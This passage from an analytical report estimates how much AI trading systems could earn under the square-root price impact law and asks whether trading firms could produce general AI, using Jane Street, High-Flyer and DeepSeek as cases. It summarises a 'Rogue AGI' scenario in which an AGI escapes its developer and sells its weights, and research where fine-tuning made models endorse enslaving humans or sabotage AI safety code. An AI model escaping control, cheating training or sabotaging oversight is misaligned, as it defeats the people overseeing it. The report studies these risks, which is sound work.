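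Albert Kyle's classic 1985 economic model instead predicts that an order four times as large would move the price four times as far. Most tests of the square-root law used the private records of a single bank or fund, and gave exponents from 0.4 to 0.7. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, had much better data. The Tokyo Stock Exchange gave them every order from January 2012 to November 2019, with identifiers that let them follow each trading account. They treated an unbroken run of purchases (or of sales) by one trader on one day as a single large order, and fitted the exponent separately for each heavily traded stock.

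The exponent averaged 0.489 over 2,299 such fits. Simulated prices that followed an exact square-root law also gave 0.489, so the method caused the small shortfall from 0.5, and the corrected average is 0.500. The law also held when Sato and Kanazawa tested 1,293 active traders individually, although the traders used very different strategies.

Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025), in *The "double" square-root law*, conclude from the same exchange's data that price impact is essentially mechanical and has little to do with what the buyer knows. Economists usually suppose that other traders raise their prices because they suspect the buyer knows something. To test this, the researchers shuffled the traders' identities, which produced artificial "orders" made up of trades by unrelated people. These moved prices just as much as the real orders did. The researchers also report that impact hardly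 depends on how many pieces a trader cuts the order into, or on how long the trader takes, as long as the order isn't too large a part of the market.

If that is right, an AI couldn't escape price impact by hiding how much it knows or by splitting its orders into smaller pieces. It might still do somewhat better than these averages, which describe the traders of the 2010s, by timing its trades well.

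### The best order for a given edge

The square-root law makes it possible to work out how much a forecast is worth. The sums in this part are this report's own. Let α be the firm's edge, which is the percentage by which it expects the price to rise for reasons unrelated to its own buying. Impact grows from zero to I as the order fills, so the average extra cost is less than I:

average cost = (1/Q) · ∫₀^Q Yσ√(q/V) dq = ⅔ · Yσ√(Q/V) = ⅔ · I

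profit = Q · (α − ⅔ · Yσ√(Q/V))

A bigger order earns the edge on more shares but makes them dearer on average. Profit is highest when the last share bought costs exactly as much extra as the edge is worth, which happens when I = α. Solving for Q gives the best order size, Q*, and the profit at that size:

Q* = V · (α/Yσ)²

best profit = Q* · α/3 = V · α³ / (3Y²σ²)

The firm therefore loses two-thirds of its edge to price impact and keeps one third. Profit grows with the cube of the edge. A firm that doubles its edge can place an order four times as large and earn twice as much on each share, so it makes eight times the profit.

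The yearly figures express the edge as a fraction R of the daily volatility, so that α = Rσ. An R of 0.1 is already a very good forecast. An R of 1 means foreseeing, for every share on every day, a move that is on average as large as a typical day's movement, which is close to perfect foresight. If V is $600 billion a day (a round figure on the scale of turnover in US shares), σ is 2%, Y is 1, and there are 250 trading days in a year, the yearly profit is $1 trillion × R³. The last column of the table rounds world output down to $100 trillion.

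| R | Best order, as a share of daily volume | Profit a year | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | $1 billion | 0.001% |
| 0.32 | 10% | $32 billion | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 25% | $125 billion | 0.13% |
| 1 | 100% | $1 trillion | 1% |

The evidence covers only the first two rows. Maitrier and colleagues found that a large order in Tokyo is most often between 0.1% and 1% of the day's volume, and that orders of 10% exist but are relatively rare. In the last row, one firm trades as much as the whole market normally does, and nobody has tested the law at that scale.

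An AI could also trade currencies, and profit rises in proportion to V. The Bank for International Settlements' 2025 survey put currency turnover at $9.6 trillion a day. Assuming σ is 0.5% for currencies, the formula gives $4 trillion × R³, or four times the profit from shares. This is surely too high, because much of that turnover consists of swaps, in which two parties exchange currencies and later reverse the exchange, so forecasting the price is of little use. Even with this overestimate, the total for both markets is only about $160 billion a year, or 0.16% of world output, if orders are 10% of volume in each.

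Another assumption makes the figures too generous, namely that the firm can sell at the forecast price without moving it. If selling has the same impact as buying, and the effect of the buying has faded by then, the best order and the profit are both a quarter as large. Profit is also inversely proportional to the square of the constant Y. Sato and Kanazawa found an average Y of 0.84 when they grouped orders by stock and 1.50 by trader. At R = 0.5, these values would change the yearly profit from $125 billion to about $177 billion and $56 billion, respectively.

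A more serious problem for the bottom rows is that V depends on other people's willingness to trade. Sato and Kanazawa left out days on which the exchange's price limits or circuit breakers (rules that halt trading after a sudden move) took effect, so their results don't cover the violent price moves that a very large trader might cause. In Maitrier and colleagues' data, traders who typically switch between buying and selling within a session are only about 8% of all traders but account for 50 to 60% of the volume of market orders (orders to trade at once at the best available price). These traders watch their results closely and could stop trading if they kept losing to one better-informed firm. If their half of the volume vanished, the firm's profit would also halve, even if nothing else changed.

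### What the best trading firms earn

The Medallion fund, run by the American investment firm Renaissance Technologies, is the most famous example of a fund that beat the market for decades. Gregory Zuckerman reports in *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) that it returned an average of 66% a year before fees between 1988 and 2018, and made more than $100 billion in trading profits. At 66% a year, $10 billion would grow to $100 trillion in about 18 years.

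The fund didn't keep compounding because Renaissance capped its size, at around $10 billion in later years, and paid out the profits. By then, most of the money in the fund belonged to the firm's own staff. They had good reason to let it compound if the strategies could have absorbed more money, so the cap is good evidence that the strategies couldn't. Returns of 66% on $10 billion come to $6.6 billion a year, which is enough to make a few hundred people very rich but is negligible relative to the world economy.

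Other firms now make much more. Jane Street is a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell at any time and earns the spread between its buying and selling prices. According to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026), it took in $39.6 billion of trading revenue in 2025, 11% more than the bank JPMorgan Chase. It has only 3,500 employees, so that is about $11 million each. IBTimes UK's *Jane Street Still on Record Pace After $15 Billion July Loss* reports that the firm made a profit of $10.3 billion on revenue of $16.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

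Jane Street then lost roughly $15 billion in July, its first losing month in about a decade. *Jane Street took $15 billion hit in July tied to Situational Awareness* (Sen, 2026) traced the loss to the firm's stake in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that bets on AI companies. A source in *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month in a decade* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026) blamed the loss partly on that stake and partly on bad bets on Asian shares. Even after July, Jane Street's trading revenue for the year so far was more than $40 billion, already above the record for all of 2025.

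Two of its competitors also made large profits. Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading racks up record $11.4bn revenue amid market volatility* reports a net profit of $7.4 billion for that firm in the second quarter of 2026, and Hedgeweek's *Citadel Securities posts record $7.3bn trading revenue* reports $3.3 billion for Citadel Securities in the same quarter. All of these figures come from leaks or unnamed sources, usually by way of another newspaper. At this pace, the three firms' revenue over a full year would be roughly $145 billion, or about 0.15% of world output. The quarter was exceptional, with violent price movements. In the formula, profit for a given R rises with both volume and volatility, which is one reason such periods are profitable.

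These revenues don't measure forecasting skill. Jane Street's total includes gains on long-term investments, and the firm invested early in the AI developer Anthropic and the computing company CoreWeave. A market maker also earns the spread on trades that other people start, while the formula describes a firm that starts its own trades and pays for their impact on prices. Still, a few thousand people with excellent software can already collect sums well above the first row of the table. The July loss illustrates a risk in the third step. A firm that has outgrown its best strategies has to put its profits into something else, where it may have no particular edge.

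### Would the mispricings run out?

The size of the market would limit how much even a very capable AI could make from trading. Some people imagine such an AI earning, say, 2% a day, which would multiply its money about 140-fold over 250 trading days. A firm that started with $1 million would have $20 billion after two years and nearly $3 trillion after three. Such returns may be possible at a small scale, but late in the third year the firm's daily bet would exceed the $600 billion traded in the whole market in a day.

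One argument that an AI trader would run out of profits is that each mispricing can yield only a limited amount. Suppose a drug company's shares trade at $10, and a trading firm's AI works out that they will be worth $20 once the results of a clinical trial appear. Only so many people will sell at $11 or $15, and the firm's own buying pushes the price towards $20, where there is nothing left to gain. More intelligence wouldn't help with that share, and it might not help much elsewhere if most remaining price movements are too random for any algorithm to predict.

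However, an AI doesn't have to keep working on the same share. A hedge fund has a limited number of analysts, and good ones take years to train, but a firm with a working AI can run more copies by buying more computers. The copies need not be cleverer than the original. Two funds of ten people each can make twice as much as one if they study different companies. An AI could also use information that no trader uses today. If it could tell from scattered data who was in a drug trial and how they were doing, it would find mispricings that no one else could see, and rivals couldn't copy the method just by watching its orders.

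Both arguments are sound, but one applies to the errors already in today's prices and the other to errors that arise later. A good enough AI could exploit the existing errors only once. News, such as a failed harvest or a factory fire, would keep creating new ones, but having more money wouldn't make them appear faster. The AI's income would therefore level off at a rate that depended on the flow of news and on how far it stayed ahead of its rivals. The Medallion fund's history fits this well, since its returns lasted for decades but the fund never came close to owning most of the world's assets.

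Profit rises with the cube of R, so it depends heavily on how an AI's edge is spread across the market. Under the earlier assumptions, an AI with a tiny edge everywhere, at R = 0.01, would earn only $1 million a year. If the same average edge were concentrated in a thirtieth of the market, with R at 0.3 there and zero elsewhere, the AI would earn $900 million. Finding something important about a few companies is worth far more than being very slightly right about all of them, so the optimists are right to look to new kinds of information.

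One way a firm might try to escape the limit is to create news. Some funds already do this when they investigate a weak company, bet against its shares and then publish what they found. An AI might be very good at such research, but only so many companies have something to hide, and a firm that moved prices with false reports would be committing fraud.

The other way is to become the counterparty to nearly every trade. Suppose the AI predicts short-term price movements so well that all other short-term traders give up. The remaining traders would be those who must trade for some other reason, such as pension funds that have to pay their members, and the firm would collect a spread on each trade with them. On $600 billion a day, or $150 trillion a year, a spread of 0.1% would bring in $150 billion. A spread of 1% would bring in $1.5 trillion if trading volume stayed the same, but it would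 fall, because investors can hold shares for years without trading and companies can sell assets to each other directly. Exchanges and regulators would also have time to act, because they would easily notice a firm collecting a spread on nearly every trade.

The amount other investors would tolerate losing sets a rough upper limit on what any of these schemes could make. The world's listed shares are worth over $100 trillion. If their owners lost 1% of that each year to a single firm, the firm would make about $1 trillion, the figure in the last row of the table. It is hard to believe they would put up with this for long.

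### What the profits could buy

Suppose a firm nevertheless made $125 billion a year for ten years and saved all of it. With $1.25 trillion, it could buy several of the world's largest manufacturers, but their factories would still make the same products as before. Buying on this scale would also drive up the prices of the companies, much as large orders do on an exchange, and governments can block takeovers or tax the profits.

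Such wealth could still matter a great deal politically, and a large enough sum would be transformative in Dafoe's sense, which includes shifts of wealth and power. But to match the industrial revolution, the money would have to pay for something that raised output and that nobody else would have funded, most obviously AI research.

*Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* (Xu and Shulman, 2021) argues that an AI's profits are the wrong place to look for its wealth. It describes a scenario in which a company called Alpha spends $1 trillion to train Alice, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. Alice copies itself onto the internet and escapes. It then avoids the "alignment tax", which is what it costs Alpha to keep its own copy doing what the company wants. But Alpha starts with between a hundred and a million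 times Alice's resources, so Alice seems unable to catch up.

Xu and Shulman consider an employee who leaves a $1 trillion hedge fund with $100 million and starts a rival. The fund has 10,000 times as much money. Even if the employee's money doubled relative to the fund's every year, catching up would take 13 years. That rate is very optimistic. As one reader pointed out in reply, catching up would take nearly 200 years if the fund earned 5% a year and the employee earned 10%. But the employee also knows the fund's trading strategies, which are a large part of what makes it valuable. Counting those, the employee has left with closer to 10% of the fund's value than 0.01%.

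Alice is in the same position, because the weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine what the model does) are the main thing Alpha paid for. Alice could sell them to a competitor, Beta. Xu and Shulman assume that a monopoly on the technology is worth one to three times its training cost, that competition halves the profits, and that Beta wins between 10% and 50% of the market. They conclude that the weights are worth between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion to Beta. The upper figure seems to leave out the halving, which would reduce it to $750 billion.

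Other readers doubted that competition would only halve the profits. Two sellers can keep undercutting each other until the price falls to the cost of production, which for software is close to zero. Xu replied that he had looked for evidence on this and found none.

In trading, the square-root law allows an estimate, again this report's own. Suppose n firms have the same forecast and trade on it at the same time, all paying the same average price, and each chooses its order knowing what the others will do. Their combined profit is 27n²/(2n + 1)³ times what a single firm would make. With two firms this is 86%, so each gets 43%. With ten it is 29%, so each gets about 3%. A stolen strategy would therefore be worth much less to its tenth buyer than to its first. If the firms raced to trade first instead, as they do in London, the value would probably fall faster.

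The weights of an AI that can only trade would be worth less than those of an AGI. Xu and Shulman tie the value of the weights to the size of the market that such models create. For an AGI, that market could be a large part of the world economy, but for a trading system it is the profit from trading, perhaps $32 billion a year at the upper limit of what the evidence supports. If the advantage lasted three years before rivals caught up, the weights would be worth less than $100 billion. A system that could only forecast prices and place orders couldn't negotiate a sale of its own weights, though a thief or a disloyal employee could.

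Xu and Shulman also give a reason to doubt that one trading firm would ever get so far ahead. They quote the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that if someone can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth spending half as much six months earlier on one that would merely transform it. Investors who see large profits coming bid up the price of researchers and computers until training a powerful model might return three times its cost, but not thirty. The same should apply to trading. If a model with R = 0.5 were expected to earn $125 billion a year, other firms would pay a lot for one nearly as good, and the leader's edge over those firms would be much smaller than its edge over today's market. This assumes that investors can see the profits coming, which is doubtful in an industry as secretive as trading.

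The sharpest criticism in the replies was that money is a poor measure of what an AI could do. An opponent with far fewer assets can steal or sabotage a company's, and a capable enough AI might gain control through persuasion or a technical breakthrough. Another reader compared this to the conquistadors, who overthrew empires with tiny forces. If that is right, the estimates in this section understate the danger from a trading system with broad abilities, because they measure only what it could earn and buy. They are a better guide to a system that can only trade.

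## How a trading firm's AI could become general

The firm in the 2020 dispute starts with a system that only trades. It could acquire a general AI in three ways. It might build one because it discovers that it can't trade well without general intelligence. It might spend its profits on a general AI that has nothing to do with trading. Or it might take a general-purpose model, train it on finance, and find that the training has changed how the model behaves on other subjects. In that last case, the model's abilities are broad from the start, and bad behaviour spreads beyond the industry.

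### Does good trading take general intelligence?

Ron Minsky, who co-leads the technology group at Jane Street, argued in 2026 that trading is in a sense "AGI-complete". Traders have to work out what things are worth, which means making predictions, and almost anything can affect what a thing is worth. According to Blockworks' *Trading toward AGI*, Minsky told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "all of the different problems of the world" end up influencing a trader's work. Patel interviewed him during a visit to one of the firm's Texas data centres, which Jane Street's *A look inside our newest data center* describes.

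The term "AGI-complete" is modeled on "NP-complete" from computer science. Roughly, a problem is NP-complete if its solutions are easy to check and every other problem with easily checked solutions can be translated into it. A fast method for solving one NP-complete problem would therefore solve all of these problems quickly. Similarly, trading is AGI-complete if a machine that traded as well as possible could also do every other kind of intellectual work.

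Minsky was speaking loosely, but the analogy holds up fairly well. The price of a drug company's shares depends on whether its drug works, so a perfect trader would have to know a great deal about medicine and every other industry. The analogy's weak point is that a trader only has to predict whether a drug works, which is usually easier than inventing one. But a machine that could accurately judge any proposed drug would be a great help in inventing one, because a chemist could give it thousands of candidates and keep the best. So perfect trading would probably require something close to general intelligence.

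However, a firm only needs to forecast a little better than the people it trades with, not perfectly, and for decades firms have done this with systems that contain no medical knowledge. Blockworks writes that Renaissance Technologies began its long run of success with an algorithm that was better than anyone else's at spotting patterns. The firms that win the London speed races react to public news a few millionths of a second before their rivals, which takes no understanding of the news.

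Jane Street's own models are specialised too. *Jane Street on GPUs, Trading, and Hiring*, a listener's summary of the interview, contrasts them with the single model that AI laboratories try to train to do everything. Jane Street builds many models, each fitted to particular streams of market data, and sometimes divides them by the share or bond they cover. The models are fairly small but train on enormous amounts of data, most of it noise. They go out of date as markets change, so the firm keeps retraining them.

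Speed is one reason for this. Some of Jane Street's strategies have to answer a message from the exchange within 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), the time light takes to travel about 30 metres. At that speed the firm runs very simple models directly on special chips attached to the network cable. It uses larger models for decisions that can wait a few milliseconds, and its largest for those that can wait hours. Marc Khoury of Hudson River Trading told Blockworks' readers much the same: large models are good at predicting prices a minute ahead, but too slow to make money from it. Much of his job is to find the best available trade-offs between accuracy and speed. (Blockworks calls these firms' own models "large language models", which doesn't fit the small, specialised networks in the summary of Minsky's interview.)

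It is also hard for a model to learn about the world from prices alone. Jane Street's largest datasets run to petabytes, or millions of gigabytes, yet an episode of the firm's podcast Signals and Threads describes machine learning in markets as a problem with little data, much noise and frequent changes in how markets behave. Both descriptions are right because a day's trading produces an enormous number of prices, but financial crises are rare, and a model can't learn much about them from more data on quiet days. Text is a much richer source, since a single newspaper article may explain why a bank failed.

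Existing trading systems don't need general intelligence, but that doesn't mean trading firms could do without it. They already get it by hiring people. According to the summary of the interview, the models work well in normal markets, while human traders are better at handling sudden, extreme changes. Days with such changes are also the most profitable for a market maker. People still negotiate many trades by chat or telephone, and they have to judge whether the other side knows something they don't.

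This gives the firm a reason to want an AI that could do the same. If the square-root law holds, profit grows with the cube of the edge, so general understanding that made a firm's forecasts 25% better would nearly double its profit. The firm could train its market models until they somehow acquire this understanding, but renting a language model that already has much of it is cheaper and much less uncertain.

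Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, describes the reverse path, in which a lab builds a general AI first and then uses it to trade. gentic.news' *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret* (2026) quotes a post in which he claims that financial markets would "almost by definition" be the easiest way to make money fast from a superhuman AI. He argues that the first lab to build one would therefore "almost certainly keep it quiet" for as long as it could, because trading would pay better than selling access to the model. If he is right, the first sign of general AI might be a fund whose profits nobody could explain.

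An AI could be better than any individual person at every intellectual task and still be worse than the market at pricing most shares, because a market price combines the knowledge of thousands of people and machines, many of them very well informed. Even if the AI did beat the market, price impact would limit its profit from US shares to perhaps $32 billion a year, by the earlier estimate. A laboratory might earn as much by selling the model openly, and it would not need thousands of employees to keep it secret.

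Unexplained profits would also raise too many false alarms. For thirty years the Medallion fund made profits that outsiders couldn't explain, and no general AI was behind them. Mollick's scenario is still useful because it reverses the usual order, with an AI laboratory building the general system first and then taking it into trading.

### From trading profits to an AI laboratory

One trading firm, the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, has already produced DeepSeek, a leading developer of general-purpose models. DeepSeek's R1 model became famous around the world in early 2025.

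High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied AI at Zhejiang University, and by 2008 he was convinced that AI would change the world. He tried several industries before he succeeded in finance. The journalist 于 (2023) dates the fund to 2015 in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, while the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) dates it to 2016. By 2021 the fund managed 100 billion yuan and used machine learning throughout its trading.

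Its computing power grew even faster than its funds. Liang recalled that the firm went from a single graphics card (the chip that most AI training runs on) to 100 cards in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and 10,000 in 2021. The last two steps were supercomputers:

| Cluster | Built | Cost | Graphics cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefly I | 2019 | about 200 million yuan | 1,100 |
| Firefly II | 2021 | 1 billion yuan | about 10,000 Nvidia A100s |

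Liang denied that High-Flyer had built these clusters to trade better and arrived at general AI by accident. "If we were doing purely quantitative investing, just a few cards would be enough," he told Yu. He attributed the purchases mainly to curiosity about what AI could do, and named as influences AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, and GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020.

In May 2023 High-Flyer set up DeepSeek as a separate company to build general AI, starting with language models. Liang said these models were "not directly related" to finance. Some staff moved over from the fund for a time, and the fund paid for the research. Liang had talked to venture capitalists, but they wanted products and a quick way to sell their shares. When asked for a commercial reason, he said there probably wasn't one, because basic research pays so badly.

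ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, written when R1 was new, reports that High-Flyer fully funded DeepSeek, which had no plans to raise money elsewhere. In 2026, however, DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), including about 20 billion yuan from Liang himself, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. The total comes from The Information, and The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* adds that Reuters could not immediately verify it. Almost all the outside investors gave up their votes, so Liang kept control.

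Liang's aims don't seem to have changed much. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* draws on leaked minutes of a four-hour meeting with investors that circulated in July 2026. Liang called the pursuit of general AI the company's "main quest", though its dangers never came up in the meeting. He also admitted that DeepSeek had considered closing its consumer products because it put so little effort into them.

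The laboratory got money, computers and engineers from the fund, but not the trading system, and nobody has described DeepSeek's language models as more developed versions of that system. One of Liang's remarks does suggest a closer tie. He said that High-Flyer had also researched whether a single concise framework could describe the entire financial market, and whether such frameworks applied more broadly. As an ambition, at least, this is close to the world-modelling trader, but the firm started again with text when it decided to build general AI.

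The limits on trading profits hardly matter on this pathway, because a firm can start an AI laboratory with a small part of its profits. The two Firefly clusters cost 1.2 billion yuan (less than $200 million), which is under 1% of the yearly profit a firm with an R of 0.32 could make by the earlier estimate. Keeping up with other laboratories costs more, but DeepSeek's whole 2026 funding round comes to less than a quarter of that profit.

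The effect of the trading money is harder to judge. High-Flyer paid for research that venture capitalists had turned down, so the work would not have found other funding in China at the time. But OpenAI had already built a model of the same kind as R1, and in 2023 Liang expected both large companies and start-ups to have their own language models within a year or so, because the methods were public. The fund's money affected who built the models, how openly they released them and how cheaply they sold them. It probably had much less effect on when anyone reaches general AI.

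Jane Street has more money than High-Flyer ever had and has so far used it differently. In April 2026 CoreWeave (2026), a company that rents out computing power for AI, announced that Jane Street had committed about $6 billion to use its machines. Jane Street also bought $1 billion of CoreWeave's shares. The firm reportedly made well over $6 billion in profit in the first quarter of that year alone. A CoreWeave executive said that Jane Street "operates like a frontier lab", though CoreWeave has a commercial interest in praising such a large customer.

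In the announcement, Jane Street discusses research in financial markets and training large models on noisy data. Minsky told Patel that much of the value lies in letting researchers try many designs quickly. The firm also has its own data centres, and the one Patel toured holds 4,032 graphics cards. That is fewer than High-Flyer had in 2021, though Jane Street's are several generations newer.

The purchase shows that a trading firm can want as much computing power as an AI laboratory while still building specialised models. Jane Street could also switch to general AI quickly, because it has the chips and, according to the summary of the interview, is hiring people with experience in training language models. Liang had both the chips and the expertise in 2021, and he also wanted to build general AI. Jane Street has not said that it wants to, and it has little commercial reason to do so, since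 by Blockworks' figures OpenAI lost almost $7 billion in the quarter in which Jane Street made its $10 billion.

### When training on finance changes behaviour elsewhere

Firms that use a general-purpose model in finance will often fine-tune it, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Experiments since 2025 have shown that fine-tuning can change much more than how the model talks about finance.

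Jan Betley, Daniel Tan, Niels Warncke and colleagues discovered the effect with code. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't mention them. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

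Two controls help explain this. Models that Betley and colleagues trained on secure code behaved normally. So did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the example had asked for it for a computer security class. The flawed code alone apparently did not cause the change. The model that did change seems to have learned from its examples that the assistant was willing to harm the person it was helping.

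Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues did the experiment with financial advice in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write several thousand exchanges in which people ask ordinary questions about money and an assistant recommends reckless risks. A second dataset contained bad medical advice, and a third contained dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. The researchers fine-tuned open Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with between half a billion and 32 billion parameters, then asked them the same eight questions as before.

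Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so nonsense didn't count. With the new datasets, the rate reached 40% in some models, and over 99% of the answers were coherent. Insecure code had produced a rate of only about 6% in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, and a third of that model's answers were incoherent. The effect appeared even in the smallest models, though it was weaker in the Gemma family.

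One of the eight questions is about making a quick buck, which is related to the bad financial advice the model was trained on. The rates for finance may therefore somewhat overstate how far the effects of that training spread to unrelated topics. The other seven questions, on subjects such as a dull marriage or a dinner party with historical figures, are far enough from investment to count as unrelated.

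Other groups have since found the same effect, at very different rates. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in several fields and got broad misalignment, while correct advice in the same fields had no such effect. In *The Devil in the Details* (2025), Craig Dickson fine-tuned nine newer open models on insecure code and found that only 0.68% of their answers were misaligned, up from 0.07% before. In *Assessing Domain-Level Susceptibility to Emergent Misalignment from Narrow Finetuning* (2026), Abhishek Mishra and colleagues compared eleven kinds of harmful training data. Misalignment ranged from zero after training on wrong answers to maths problems to 88% after training on gory film trivia. They also trained models to misbehave when a trigger phrase appeared, and the phrase made the most difference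 in models trained on risky financial advice or toxic legal advice.

It is still not obvious why a model should learn a broad lesson when a narrow one would do. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained a model that gave bad medical advice but was otherwise normal. This worked only when they penalised any change in its answers on other subjects during training. Without the penalty, the model learned to behave badly in general, which fitted the examples with a smaller change to the model. A firm that fine-tunes a model for finance and never checks its behaviour on other subjects is training without that penalty.

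A trading firm, however, has no reason to train a model on reckless advice. It would train on profit, and these experiments don't show that training on profit makes a model malicious. The closest evidence comes from research on reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training through a trick instead of doing the task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing such tricks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where the tricks worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways it hadn't been trained to, and in one test it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research 12% of the time.

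Real profit is harder to fake than a passed software test, which is an advantage for the trading firm. But firms also train models in simulated markets, where a model may discover that the simulator fills orders at prices no real exchange would offer. A model that learns to exploit this has learned to cheat, much as Anthropic's model did.

The remedies look easy when people know to apply them. OpenAI's researchers restored normal behaviour by fine-tuning the model on a few hundred good examples. Anthropic's researchers found that if they told the model during training that the tricks were acceptable, it still used them but mostly stopped misbehaving elsewhere. A trading firm would have difficulty noticing the problem. If a model may only place orders, nobody asks it questions such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and its returns might look excellent. The firm would discover the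 change only after giving the model wider permissions.

None of this applies to the specialised networks that Jane Street and its competitors build. Those networks only turn market data into price forecasts, so they have no behaviour on other subjects that training could damage. The route matters only to the extent that firms use general-purpose models to trade.

### How well general-purpose models trade

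A fair test of a language model as a trader must use prices from after the model's training data ends, or run in real time. News up to 2025 includes which shares did well in 2023, so a model trained on it could profit in a replay of 2023 prices without being able to predict new ones. Xiangyu Li, Yawen Zeng and colleagues found in *Profit Mirage* (2025) that the impressive returns of language-model traders largely disappeared once the test moved past the end of the models' training data.

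*StockBench* (2025), by Yanxu Chen, Zijun Yao and colleagues, tested how well AI models traded stocks over 82 trading days from March to June 2025. Each model started with $100,000 and received daily prices, company figures and news for 20 large American companies. Buying equal amounts of all 20 stocks and holding them returned 0.4%. The best model, a version of Qwen3, returned 2.5%, and Claude 4 Sonnet returned 2.2%. GPT-5 returned 0.3%, slightly less than buying and holding, and two smaller OpenAI models lost money. Many of the models also avoided some of the worst of the market's fall in April. But in a test on a different period, when the market was declining, none of the models beat buying and holding.

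Results were more extreme when models traded real money. In October 2025, the company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures in a competition called Alpha Arena. The models received prices and other market figures but no news, and they could borrow to make larger bets. After about 17 days, Qwen3 Max had gained 22% and DeepSeek V3.1 about 5%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had lost 31%, Grok 4 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 57% and GPT-5 63%. Bitcoin ended the period close to where it began, so simply holding it would have easily beaten the four models that lost money.

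*LiveTradeBench* (2025), by Haofei Yu, Fenghai Li and Jiaxuan You, followed 21 models for 50 days as they managed imaginary portfolios of American shares and prediction-market bets at live prices. The models' scores on a popular chatbot ranking did not predict their returns. GPT-5's results in the other two tests are consistent with this, since it was among the weakest models in them despite being among the strongest of its time at most things.

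All of these tests were too short to identify a good trader. The usual measure of skill is the Sharpe ratio, S, which is a strategy's yearly return above that of a safe asset, divided by the yearly volatility of its returns. If each day's result is independent of the others, a record of T years lies S·√T standard errors above zero. People commonly ask for two standard errors before they rule out luck, so the record has to last at least

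T = (2/S)² years

A strategy with an S of 1, which most fund managers would be glad to have, needs four years to stand out from luck. The next table, calculated for this report, reverses the formula to show the S a model would have needed for its success to do so.

| Test | Length | Sharpe ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| StockBench | 82 trading days | 3.5 |
| LiveTradeBench | 50 trading days | 4.5 |
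| Alpha Arena | 17 days, in a market that never closes | 9 |

Few funds sustain an S of 3.5, so Qwen's 22% gain is weak evidence that it can trade, and GPT-5's loss is only slightly better evidence that it can't. Heavy losses do show poor risk control, since a cautious trader with no skill would not lose 63% in 17 days. These models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and their successors are far stronger in other fields. The results are a reason to doubt that the language models of 2025 had a large edge in the market, but they don't show whether later models have one.

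*Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, November 2026) reports that traders expect to keep their work for a while, because AI agents might go rogue and because human relationships are valuable in the business. Traders have a stake in whether machines replace them. But both reasons concern trust rather than forecasting ability, and even an agent that picked shares brilliantly would still need somebody to give it control of the money.

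### Which is happening faster

General-purpose models have nevertheless entered trading firms quickly, mostly to help with research. Republic World's *Agentic AI Now Runs Research* describes a system at the investment firm Man Group in which one AI agent proposes trading ideas, a second writes the code to test them and a third checks the results. At another firm, Balyasny, about 95% of investment teams reportedly use an internal AI research platform, and one agent cut the time for an economic analysis from two days to about 30 minutes. The firms supplied these figures, and people at both still decide how to invest the money. Staff at Hudson River Trading use so much AI that their spending on it is a subject of Odd Lots' *Inside Hudson River Trading's Blistering Token Burn*.

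Outside the large firms, people hand over more control to AI. In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That's terrifying*, a hydrologist in Calgary who had never traded describes telling Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, what he wanted. Within a week he had a program that reads the news, uses a language model to estimate probabilities and bets on prediction markets day and night. He doesn't report whether it makes money. He cites figures showing that AI agents run more than 30% of the accounts on Polymarket, one of the largest of these markets. Regulated finance is moving more slowly. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged in April 2026 that the financial system had not yet adopted such AI in a way that would threaten its stability.

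Examples of trading models becoming general are much harder to find. These models have grown from simple linear formulas into deep neural networks that use many more kinds of data, and they may grow much further with $6 billion of computing. But they still produce only better price forecasts. No firm has reported that a model trained on markets learned to write software or plan an experiment.

In 2023 Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, an early language model for finance with 50 billion parameters, on a mixture of financial and general text. Within months, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Xianzhi Li, Samuel Chan and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4, which wasn't built for finance, did better than BloombergGPT on several financial tasks. Blockworks reports that off-the-shelf models still can't turn years of market data into a two-minute price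 forecast, so trading firms will probably keep building their own models for that. For work that depends on understanding the world, they can use models that AI laboratories have already paid to train.

The world-modelling trader, which learned its broad abilities from profit alone, is therefore the least likely of the three systems in the opening comparison to matter. The language model with permission to trade is already in use.

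## How trading systems could disrupt the whole economy

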